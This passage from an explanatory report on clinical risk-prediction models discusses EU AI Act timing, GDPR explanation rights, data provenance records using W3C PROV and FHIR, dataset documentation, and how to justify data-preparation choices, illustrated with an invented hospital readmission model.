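Under this division, a person whose insurer raises their premium because of a risk score can demand an explanation, but this article gives no such right to a patient whose doctor misses a cancer by relying on a score. The article would cover the Copenhagen model that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest.

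The readmission model is harder to classify. A public hospital that offers follow-up to everyone at 30% or above, and to nobody below, is using the score much like an eligibility test. A patient at 16% could argue that Annex III applies. The hospital would reply that it was estimating medical need and that nobody had applied for a service. The wording allows both arguments, but the hospital's is stronger if clinicians can offer follow-up to patients below the threshold.

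### The new timetable

The duties in Articles 10 to 14 do not apply yet. The amending regulation, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, took effect three days later and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into medical devices and other regulated products, including software that is itself a device, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Parliament passed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

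The new dates are fixed. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had wanted the start to depend on whether the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both rejected this. Developers may therefore have to comply in 2028 even if the standards aren't finished.

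The regulation did not expressly postpone Article 86, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so anyone who invoked Article 86 before then would probably face the objection that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet.

Products already in use have a further exemption. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a product before the start date, later units of the same type are also exempt from the new duties until the design changes significantly. A readmission product that reached the market in July 2028 could stay on sale for years without an Annex IV file, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining a model on newer patients might or might not count as a significant design change. Device law, which has its own requirements for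 technical documentation and instructions, applies throughout.

The 2028 duties may still be reduced. The amending regulation requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where developers can skip requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because sector law already gives equal or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) lists medical devices among the sectors covered. Device law already requires evidence of safety and performance, so the two sets of rules partly overlap. The case for exempting developers from Article 10 looks weaker, because device law has no comparably detailed provision on the origin and preparation of training data.

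### The proposed revision of device law

The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025), dated 16 December, would go much further. It would revise the regulations on medical devices and on diagnostic tests, and move both from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products covered by Section B laws.

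The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that under the proposed changes, the Commission would still have to take the high-risk requirements into account. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, adds that a requirement would bind device makers only if the Commission adopted a further legal act to apply it. The requirements described above for a technical file, logs and instructions would therefore not apply to medical devices until it did so, and their wording could change.

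Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* explains that the proposal would also put some software in lower risk classes and reduce the role of notified bodies. Even if devices stayed in Section A, dropping to class I would generally free the readmission product from needing a notified body, and without that requirement it would not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

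As of early December 2026, the revision is not law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. The Council must also agree. Cuatrecasas notes that Parliament tried to move every product law to Section B during the talks on the AI Act amendments, but the final text moved only machinery. Developers preparing for August 2028 may never face these duties in their current form.

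### What the Court of Justice requires of an explanation

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, people can obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 restricts, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this phrase means in a case about a phone contract.

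In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The credit company told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The explanation she received was readable but apparently did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

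An expert for the Vienna court thought the company should hand over her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation against other cases.

The CJEU instead held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from giving an explanation. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell her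 how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The judgment thus lets a company leave out detail to keep an explanation readable, but the words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must still be accurate. The judgment gives less guidance on how anyone would detect an inaccurate explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the customer to verify it. The CJEU confirmed that she could check her personal data for errors and that the company must explain why the "actual" result differed from the one it had sent her. It did not adopt the expert's list, so a person given a plausible but false explanation may need a regulator or a judge to show that it is false.

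Trade secrets cannot block the right altogether. A company that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

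### From a credit score to a doctor's decision

All of this depends on Article 22, which applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A hospital could answer that its software advises and a doctor decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued similarly in the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it supplied scores and the banks decided on the loans.

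The CJEU rejected the argument and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's act counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give an explanation, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

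The reasoning partly applies to medicine. A hospital that buys a readmission model may understand it no better than a bank understands a credit score, and access to care is at least as significant as a loan. But a doctor who examines the patient has a lot of information that is not in the score, and can depart from it. The importance of this difference would depend mainly on how often doctors do so. If they followed the score in nearly every case, their review would resemble the bank's. European data protection authorities similarly say in their guidelines that human involvement has to be meaningful and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

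For the readmission model, whether a decision is solely automated may depend on which side of the 30% threshold the patient's score falls. At 32%, the clinician sees a flag, considers the patient and decides whether to arrange follow-up, so the decision is probably not solely automated. Another patient scores 16% because an earlier admission was at another hospital. If the software raises no flag, no clinician may ever consider extra follow-up. The score alone then determines the outcome, which is much closer to the situation in SCHUFA. The hospital might still argue that failing to offer an optional service is not a decision, although the Court reads "decision" broadly.

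If Article 22 does apply, it prohibits such decisions unless an exception covers them, so explaining them is not enough. Because the decisions use health data, the hospital would need safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The simplest way to keep the decisions outside Article 22 is to have a clinician properly review patients below the threshold too.

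The hospital could easily write an explanation for the patient: "Our records show no recent earlier admission. If they had shown one, your estimated risk would have been 32%, and we would have offered you extra follow-up." This follows the Court's suggestion and accurately describes the model. It is more useful than the formula because it gives the patient the one fact needed to challenge the result. If the model had dozens of inputs, however, the hospital would have to choose which changes to mention, and a poor choice could leave out the input that was wrong.

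If a doctor properly reviews the score, Article 22 no longer applies and the patient's legal position is weaker. Article 86 of the AI Act probably does not cover an ordinary medical device either. The GDPR grants information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions, which leaves room for a wider duty but does not clearly create one. The patient can still obtain the data on file and any available information about where the data came from, and can have errors corrected. The patient has to ask the doctor for the reasons behind the score, and the doctor can answer only if the developer has given the hospital a way to find out.

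## Recording where the data came from

A doctor can tell a patient where the facts behind a score came from only if someone recorded this as the data moved. European law will require many developers to keep such records, but much published work has none. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where people share data for practice and competitions. According to QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the research, the datasets come with almost no information about how the data were collected or whether the patients were real, yet 125 peer-reviewed studies had used them. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that clinicians had probably used three of the resulting models in practice, and that developers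 had built another 11 into tools for computers or phones.

Journals have started to retract these papers. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), two recent notices in *Scientific Reports* state that the data's "provenance and validity cannot be confirmed". One of the datasets was still online in late July 2026, and a preprint that month defended its use on the grounds that it was "widely adopted". Neither wide use nor later analysis can supply the missing facts about where the data came from.

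### What to write down

A lineage record should let an outsider trace any value to its source without asking the people who built the model. The record for the invented readmission model might look like this.

| What to record | Example entry | What a stranger can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source system and site | Laboratory system and admissions register, this hospital only | Which events could never appear in the data |
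| Dates | Discharges from 2021 to 2023, extracted on 4 March 2024 | Whether each test came before the outcome |
| Extraction query | Full text of the query, which leaves out patients who died in hospital | Whether the same request returns the same records |
| Units | Creatinine in mg/dL, with the laboratory's code for the test | Whether two numbers mean the same thing |
| Who supplied the outcome labels | Billing clerks, who coded each return as planned or unplanned | Whose judgement the model learned from |
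| De-identification | Names removed, each patient's dates shifted by a random number of days | What the privacy protection changed |
| Code version | Preparation script 2.3 | Which rules applied on that day |
| Fingerprint | A hash of the finished file | Whether this is the file the team used |

Dates show whether a model can predict future disease or only detect existing disease. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review of 169 AI studies, found that 60 of them used the same 400-case dataset or a copy of it. Another 10 used other public benchmarks. All 70 detected disease that patients already had. The studies that predicted future disease used sources in which researchers could separate earlier measurements from the later outcome.

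*Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which combined kidney patients' records from several sources, reports up to six units for creatinine in a single source. Where many results had no unit, the study assigned the one that best fitted the distribution of the values. The test code matters too, because creatinine has many possible codes, depending on the unit, body fluid and laboratory method, according to *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (2026) suggests requiring a unit at the point of entry and forbidding free text, but warns that a team combining data from many hospitals cannot rely on this.

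De-identification can remove useful information from the rest of the record. If the team shifts all of one patient's dates by the same number of days, the intervals between them stay the same, but nobody can tell from the shifted data which results came before the laboratory replaced a machine. The team should note such equipment changes before it shifts the dates.

The fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string. If a newly calculated string matches the recorded one, the file has not changed, though it may have been wrong from the start.

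Software should write most of these entries as each step runs, since people who reconstruct them months later have to rely on memory. The team should also keep the raw extract, because staff correct hospital records over time and the same query may return different results next year. A colleague who did not work on the model can then test the record by picking a few patients, tracing their values to the source and rebuilding the file. If the colleague has to ask the team a question, the team should add the answer to the record.

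### Linking the entries

A list of facts about a dataset does not show how one patient's blood test became one patient's score. For that, each entry has to point to the one before it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general way to do this. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes any history in terms of three things:

- An entity is a thing, such as a file or a test result.
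- An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

Standard relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity "used" one entity, a new entity "wasGeneratedBy" the activity, and the activity "wasAssociatedWith" an agent. A fourth relation, "wasDerivedFrom", links the new entity directly to the old one. It is a stronger claim than "used", because an activity can use something that doesn't affect the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, a model may receive a creatinine value and give it no weight, so a lineage record can show which facts reached the model but not which ones affected its output.

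Hospitals increasingly exchange records in FHIR, a format maintained by the standards organisation HL7. FHIR divides a record into units called resources, such as a patient or a test result. One type, the Provenance resource, adapts the W3C model to health data. HL7's *Resource Provenance*, a draft for the sixth release of FHIR, specifies that each Provenance resource describes a single activity. Three simplified, linked entries for the patient who scored 32% might read as follows.

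| FHIR field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `target` (what the activity produced) | Laboratory result: creatinine 88 µmol/L | Model input: creatinine 88 mg/dL, "raised" | Score: 32% |
| `entity` (what it used) | Blood sample | Laboratory result from entry 1 | Model input from entry 2, and the earlier admission |
| `activity` | Measure creatinine | Prepare the value for the model | Calculate the risk |
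| `agent` | Hospital laboratory | Preparation script 2.3, on behalf of the data team | Readmission model, version 4 |
| `occurred` | 9 June, 06:50 | 9 June, 10:42 | 9 June, 10:43 |
| `why` | Routine test before discharge | No unit received, mg/dL assumed | Discharge planned |

The `why` field is new in the draft; version 5, the current release, doesn't have it. The team can use it to record why something happened as well as what happened. But the only compulsory fields are the target and at least one agent. A hospital could therefore produce valid entries that omit what an activity used, and nobody could trace the data back to its source. To prevent this, the hospital has to make the `entity` field, which records those inputs, compulsory itself. References should also identify the exact version of each result, in case the laboratory later corrects it.

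A separate resource, AuditEvent, logs events such as people reading a record. The hospital would need it to find out which clinicians had seen the 32%.

### A normal result recorded as raised

Suppose the clinician planning this patient's discharge sees the score of 32% and two reasons for it, a recent previous admission and raised creatinine. The patient has never had kidney trouble, so the clinician asks the data team to check.

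The team reads the entries in reverse order. The score in entry 3 used a creatinine of 88 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). That value came from the laboratory result in entry 1, which was 88 µmol/L (micromoles per litre). The extraction query had copied the number without its unit, and the script had treated it as mg/dL.

*An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records by incorporating clinical knowledge* gives the conversion factor for creatinine as 11.312 mg/dL for each millimole per litre. The patient's 88 µmol/L is 0.088 millimoles per litre, or about 1.0 mg/dL (0.088 × 11.312), which is normal. The script had made the value roughly 88 times too high. With the correct value, the earlier admission is the patient's only risk factor, so the risk is 22%, below the 30% threshold for extra follow-up.

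The model received "raised" as an input, and this added 10 percentage points, so the stated reason described the model accurately. But the reason was wrong about the patient, and a test that only compared the explanation with the model would not have detected the error.

A clinician who saw a creatinine of 88 mg/dL would probably have questioned it at once, because it is far outside the range doctors expect. But the script converted the number to a yes or no before the model used it, and the screen showed only "raised creatinine", which is believable for a patient with heart failure.

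The team can now search the log for every other value that script 2.3 prepared without a unit. Any normal result in µmol/L would be far above the normal range if read as mg/dL, so the script will have marked all of these patients' results as raised. For patients with no earlier admission, the error increased the predicted risk from 12% to 16% but did not change the decision. Patients with an earlier admission received an offer that their correct score did not justify.

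The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. If a clearly raised result of 1.8 mg/dL were read as 1.8 µmol/L, it would fall below any cut-off. A patient with an earlier admission would then miss the follow-up, and no flag would prompt anyone to look.

The team also has to find out whether the fault affected the 12,000 past discharges. If it did, "raised" meant something different for some of the patients the model learned from, and all four percentages in the risk table may be wrong, including the corrected 22%.

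Recording a measurement's unit takes only a few characters, but when it is missing, sometimes nobody can work it out later. *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability of the NCCID clinical data* describes this problem in a British collection of records and chest images from the COVID-19 pandemic. Some creatinine values lay between 0.5 and 20, too low for µmol/L. They might have been in mg/dL, or they might have been wrong. The researchers found no pattern that showed which, so they discarded the values. Urea, another blood marker, was harder because its typical ranges in the two possible units overlap, and the researchers could not tell which hospitals had used which unit.

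### Describing the dataset as a whole

A log of individual values does little to help a hospital committee judge whether the 12,000 discharges resemble its own patients. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document for this purpose, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet answers questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions include whether the dataset is a sample of something larger, why any information is missing, and whether the creators kept the raw data. They are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers.

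Gebru and colleagues do not want software to fill in datasheets, because answering the questions is meant to make creators think about their choices while they can still change them. They also state that datasheets are not intended for tracking data provenance or versions, and do not prove what a dataset contains. People should therefore write the datasheet and leave the log to software. It seems reasonable to let software supply the datasheet's counts and dates, as long as a person still has to explain them.

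People who document datasets tend to skip the questions about where the data came from. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked the documentation of public datasets and found that the sections on collection and data processing were the least complete, often containing no information, while the section on uses was the most complete.

The STANDING Together recommendations focus on who is in the data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. In the first of three online rounds, 194 participants voted on draft items. At a meeting in 2023, 26 people settled the final list, with each item needing at least 70% of the votes.

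Under the recommendations, dataset creators should provide a plain-language summary of where the data came from. They should list the groups of patients in the dataset, name any groups they know to be missing, and report how often an attribute such as ethnicity appears as "unknown" or "other". They should also say what patients were told about the use of their data and how they protected patients' identities.

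Alderman and colleagues also ask who decided on the outcome labels and how the labels were produced. They cite an algorithm that used the past cost of a patient's care to estimate the patient's need. Because less had historically been spent on Black patients' care, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Even a flawless lineage for every cost figure would not have made cost a good measure of need.

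For the readmission model, the creators would have to report both gaps in the data (deaths in hospital and admissions elsewhere) and name any group of patients that the gaps affect more. A committee could then see the problem before buying the model. The recommendations represent the considered opinion of a large and varied group, not evidence that documenting datasets this way leads to fairer models. Alderman and colleagues accept that developers cannot always meet every item, and ask them to say which items they have not met and why.

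### A proposal for clinical text

Doctors' notes are harder to document than laboratory results because the notes contain names and places that are difficult to remove completely, hospitals copy passages from one note to the next, and the labels often come from billing codes. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, January 2026) proposes TeMLM, a package for language models trained on such notes. The package consists of a datasheet, a model card and a lineage log based on the W3C model.

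The datasheet adds sections on de-identification, labelling, missing data and overlap between the training and test notes. The log has required fields for eight kinds of event, from extraction to release. An extraction entry, for example, must include the source system, query, time, filters and a hash of the output. Because the model card refers to hashes in the log, a reader can check that a team released the same model it tested.

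TeMLM also turns parts of the documentation into numbers. Completeness is the share of required fields that have an entry, and Imanov and colleagues recommend releasing nothing below 100%. Another measure is the share of test notes that closely resemble at least one training note. If this share is high, the model may score well because it was trained on near-copies of the test notes.

The completeness score counts a field as complete if it has any entry and a version stamp. In the readmission example, "mg/dL" in the unit field would count. A required unit field would have caught the missing unit, but it would also have accepted the unit that the script wrongly assumed.

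Imanov and colleagues demonstrated the package on 498,000 notes that software had generated from templates, with no real patients. The demonstration shows that a team can fill in the documents and run the calculations, but it provides little evidence of how the package would handle hospital records, where units go missing and staff change how they write. Imanov and colleagues say that results from real runs should replace the model scores, which are "illustrative" placeholders. The overlap figures are also unclear, because the paper gives the same four percentages once as a share of training notes and once as a share of test notes, which are different quantities.

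In the demonstration, no auditors looked for a planted fault and no clinicians used the documents. It also did not measure the cost, which Imanov and colleagues expect to be high for older systems not designed to keep a log. TeMLM is a useful list of what to record about clinical text, but it is unknown whether it helps anyone find errors.

### A short summary with the full log behind it

A complete log is far too long to read. With two entries for each fact, the 12,000 discharges behind the two-input model produce 48,000 entries, and a model with 40 inputs would produce 960,000. A clinician has time to read about ten words, but a summary that short, such as "high risk: recent admission, raised creatinine", is the kind that hid the unit error.

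The summary should keep the details that would let a clinician spot a mistake, and link each one to its entry in the log. "Creatinine 88 mg/dL, 9 June: raised" is hardly longer than "raised creatinine", and most doctors would see that something was wrong. Adding the laboratory's own figure, 88 µmol/L, would reveal the mismatched units even to someone who did not know the normal range. Software should generate this line from the log, so that the screen shows the value the model used.

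*24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women with unit conversion failure* (2026) describes a case that shows why both parts are necessary. A laboratory reported that a woman had passed 547.87 grams of protein in her urine in a day. Her doctor saw that this did not fit her condition. The laboratory professional who received the query could not find the cause and took a week to tell the quality supervisor. An alarm code sent with the result had disrupted the automatic unit conversion. The error was visible from the number alone, but explaining it required tracing the result from one system to the next.

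HL7's draft standard, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, has a similar structure. It requires a short label on any record that AI has produced or changed, while a more detailed Provenance resource is optional. The label indicates only that AI was involved, so it would not have helped with the creatinine result. A hospital that wanted to trace such errors would have to require the Provenance resource as well.

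Judging by how clinicians use the American source attributes, few will follow the links. The links are mainly for the data team and auditors, who can check a random sample of scores. If 5% of scores contain a traceable fault, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty score.

Privacy limits who can do this checking. The full log identifies patients and shows when they were tested. Imanov and colleagues suggest a public version with totals and hashes, and a private version that stays in the hospital. FHIR permits something similar, because an entry may refer to a record that the reader cannot open. An outsider with the public version might notice that script 2.3 assumes mg/dL when the unit is missing, but only somebody with access to the private log could discover that this patient's result was in µmol/L. Hospitals should avoid publishing hashes of individual patient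 numbers, since anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

Trade secrecy mostly affects the training data. A company may not want competitors to know which hospitals supplied its records or how it selected them. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and argue that a descriptive summary is still valuable when a company does not share the data. However, the hospital has to trust the company's summary unless an auditor can compare it with the log under a confidentiality agreement.

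A company has a much weaker case for keeping a single patient's inputs secret, because the hospital supplied them. The hospital can require in its contract that the software return the value and unit it used for each input with every score. This would have exposed the creatinine error without revealing the model's formula.

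## Justifying how the data were prepared

A lineage record can show that a script deleted 3,600 discharges on a certain day, but not whether the team had a good reason. An adequate reason states what the team did and why, how many records it affected, which alternatives the team tried and how the results changed. "Standard cleaning was applied" includes none of this, so a reader cannot tell whether the team corrected ten typing errors or removed a third of the patients.

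Vague descriptions also stop other researchers from checking the work. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* (2020) describes a review of 28 studies that all used MIMIC, a public database of Boston hospital records, to predict death. The reviewers tried to rebuild each study's group of patients from its published description. More than half of the rebuilt groups differed in size from the reported ones by over 25%, because the rules for including patients were unclear.

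Seven choices come up in almost every clinical prediction model.

| Choice | A reason that explains little | What an adequate reason would add |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients to include | "We excluded ineligible patients" | Each rule, how many patients it removed and how often they had the outcome |
| How to define the outcome | "We predicted readmission" | Which returns count, what happens to deaths, and the rate under other definitions |
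| The moment of prediction | "We used data from the hospital stay" | When each input became available in the record |
| Missing values | "We removed incomplete records" | How the removed patients differed, and the results with them kept in |
| Outliers | "Standard cleaning was applied" | The limits, their medical basis and the number of values outside them |
| Grouping of codes | "We grouped diagnoses into categories" | What each group contains, and the results with finer groups |
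| Rebalancing of rare outcomes | "We balanced the data" | By how much, and whether the team corrected the predicted risks afterwards |

### Which patients to include

Some exclusions need little justification. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) list more than 40 problems in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, drawing on other studies and their own work with records from a Belgian university hospital. For example, most hospital databases contain invented patients that staff use to test new software, and an extraction can copy the same admission twice under different numbers. A team that removes such records only needs to say how it found them and how many there were.

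Whether other exclusions are justified depends on when the model runs. The invented readmission model leaves out patients who died in hospital, which is reasonable because it runs at discharge, when the hospital knows who survived. If the hospital later ran the same model on the first day of the stay, the exclusion would be a mistake, because the model would have learned only from survivors. Albu and colleagues warn against using later information to select patients in this way.

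Diagnosis codes cause a similar problem. Suppose the team found its 12,000 discharges by searching for heart failure codes. Clerks usually assign those codes after the patient has gone home, so on the day of discharge the software has to recognise heart failure patients another way, perhaps from the reason for admission. The team should report how many of the 12,000 that method would have found. If it would have found only 9,000, the hospital needs to know who the other 3,000 were.

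### How to define the outcome

The outcome in the data is often a stand-in for what the hospital cares about. The readmission team wants to know who needs extra help after discharge, but its records show only who came back. A patient who dies at home in the second week is counted as "not readmitted", the same as one who recovers. Suppose 240 of the 12,000 patients died this way. Unplanned returns alone come to 2,040, or 17% of discharges, and adding the deaths gives 2,280, or 19%. The team could defend either definition, but it should report both figures and whether the model ranks patients differently under each.

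The best-known example of a stand-in failing is the cost-based algorithm described earlier, which underestimated how ill Black patients were because less had been spent on their care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined this commercial product, which American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), the gap in spending came from unequal access to care and made Black patients less likely to be chosen than equally sick White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of extra-care patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to figures repeated in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* (2022). The finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*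 (2026) points out, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the usual validity checks would have approved cost as a measure. A team therefore has to justify its choice of outcome separately from the model's performance. One way is to label the same patients with several outcomes and compare them by group, as the 2025 study did with total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions.

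*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022), which its developers tried out on 30-day readmission models, includes a question about whether the outcome is an appropriate proxy for patients' health or needs. For the invented model, the answer is "only partly", because the model, like Stanford's proposed cancer model, would favour patients who readily seek care over equally ill patients who stay at home.

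### The moment of prediction and what was known then

Leakage occurs when a model learns from information that nobody would have at the time of prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how much it can inflate results. They took 422,534 admissions from the MIMIC database, 2% of which ended in death, and trained three types of model to predict those deaths using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission.

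On admissions kept aside for testing, the models had an AUROC between 0.971 and 0.976, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.976 means that, given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 98 times in 100. The scores were higher than those of published models that used far more of the record. But the codes most strongly linked to death included cardiac arrest, brain death and a palliative care visit. Coders finalise these codes after discharge, so a doctor could not have had this prediction in time to use it.

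Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC, starting with those cited most often per year. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against this. The review does not show how much each of the 37 studies gained from the codes, and covers only MIMIC. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that private hospital data are no better but acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

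Albu and colleagues consider timing less of a problem for models that run at the end of a stay, such as readmission models. Discharge codes would still arrive too late for the invented model, and blood test results can too. If a nurse takes blood at 07:00, the patient leaves at noon, and the laboratory releases the result at 14:00, a file extracted a year later will contain a result the software never had. Albu and colleagues recommend selecting inputs by the time they entered the record. For an outcome based on laboratory results, they recommend using the time the sample was taken, which better reflects when the patient became ill.

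Timestamps in the record can mislead. A nurse may see a patient at 09:12 and enter the visit at 11:31, and the software may then store a default time of 08:00. Coders add a diagnosis code's "present on admission" flag afterwards, so the flag does not prove that doctors knew of the condition early.

Ramadan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish a short "variable availability statement" giving the source and timing of each type of input. For the readmission model it might read: "The model runs at noon on the day of discharge. Earlier admissions come from the hospital register as it stood that morning, and creatinine is the latest result released before noon." The team can test this statement with Albu and colleagues' method, preparing the data once from the full record of the stay and once from only what the system held at the moment of prediction. If the inputs differ, information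 from after that moment has leaked into the version prepared from the full record.

### Missing values

Suppose the readmission team wants to add a third fact, the result of a blood test for heart strain. Of the 12,000 discharges, 8,400 have a result and 3,600 do not. Among the tested patients, 20% (1,680) were readmitted, compared with 10% (360) of the untested. The overall readmission rate was 17% (2,040 of 12,000).

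The difference is to be expected, because doctors tend to order a test when something worries them, so a missing result is itself a sign that the patient seemed well. If the team drops the incomplete records, it keeps 8,400 patients with a readmission rate of 20% and loses this information.

The hospital will still discharge untested patients, and someone may run the model on them with a typical value in place of the missing result. If they otherwise look like the tested patients, the model will give them an average risk of 20% when their true average is 10%. An untested patient whose real risk is 16% might score 32% and be offered follow-up meant for patients at twice their real risk.

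Dropping records is only one of the options. The table assumes throughout that the two groups look alike on every other fact.

| What the team does | Discharges used | Average prediction for tested patients (true rate 20%) | Average prediction for untested patients (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops patients without the test | 8,400 | 20% | 20% |
| Keeps everyone and leaves the test out of the model | 12,000 | 17% | 17% |
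| Keeps everyone and marks who had no test | 12,000 | 20% | 10% |

Estimating the missing results from the other facts would not help much, because untested and tested patients look the same on those facts. The marker for a missing result gives the right averages only while doctors keep ordering the test for the same kinds of patient. If the hospital began to test everyone, healthier patients would lose the marker, and the model might score them like patients who were tested because their doctors were worried.

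A team that dropped the records might write, "We removed incomplete records to ensure data quality." Two better sentences would disclose the problem:

"We removed 3,600 of 12,000 discharges (30%) because the patients had no heart-strain test. Of these patients, 10% were readmitted, compared with 20% of those we kept. The model may therefore show about twice the true risk for patients who have not had the test, and clinicians should not use it for them."

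A review committee could act on this at once, for example by asking the software supplier to block the score when there is no test result. To complete the reason, the team should add what happened when it kept everyone and marked the missing results, or say that it never tried this.

### Outliers and other filters

Teams often remove values that look wrong, and sometimes they exclude all of a patient's data. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such filters one at a time. They worked mainly with an older version of MIMIC, using seven vital signs from the first 24 hours of each admission. For each filter, they trained the same type of model to predict two outcomes, death in hospital and more than three days in intensive care, and compared the results with those from unfiltered data.

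Their limits for heart rate are a good example of a justified choice. They kept every value from 1 to 600 beats per minute, explaining that an adult's heart rate can reach 500 during ventricular fibrillation, a deadly disturbance of rhythm, and that a tighter limit would have deleted records of real emergencies. The filter removed 507 of 1,158,296 records. The highest value fell from 9,999,999 to 459 and the mean from 98.6 to 90, while the median stayed at 86. A single entry of 9,999,999 is enough to explain nearly all of the change in the mean, because it adds 8.6 beats to the average of 1.16 million records.

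Filters that removed whole patients were harder to defend. One dropped every patient with at least ten hours in a row missing for any vital sign, and another dropped those with 10% or more of their values missing or zero. Patients often come off the monitors to go for a scan or an operation, so these rules probably remove many of the sicker ones. The 10% filter changed which patients the model was learning to tell apart, moving most of the average vital signs in opposite directions for those who died and those who survived.

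Subedar and colleagues contradict themselves, reporting in one passage that all the filters of this kind made predictions of death much worse and in another that the 10% filter improved them by separating the two groups. The study is therefore better evidence that such filters change the task than of whether they improve or worsen the results. It also covers only one type of model and a narrow set of inputs.

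They suggest two checks for other teams. The first is to compare the average of each input before and after filtering, separately for patients with and without the outcome. The second is to use McNemar's test to check whether the model makes different mistakes after filtering. They treat a p-value below 0.0001 as a sign that the filter has changed the problem. That threshold looks too simple, because with about 46,000 patients even a small, harmless change can produce a tiny p-value. Comparing averages is more useful because a clinician can judge whether a shift makes medical sense.

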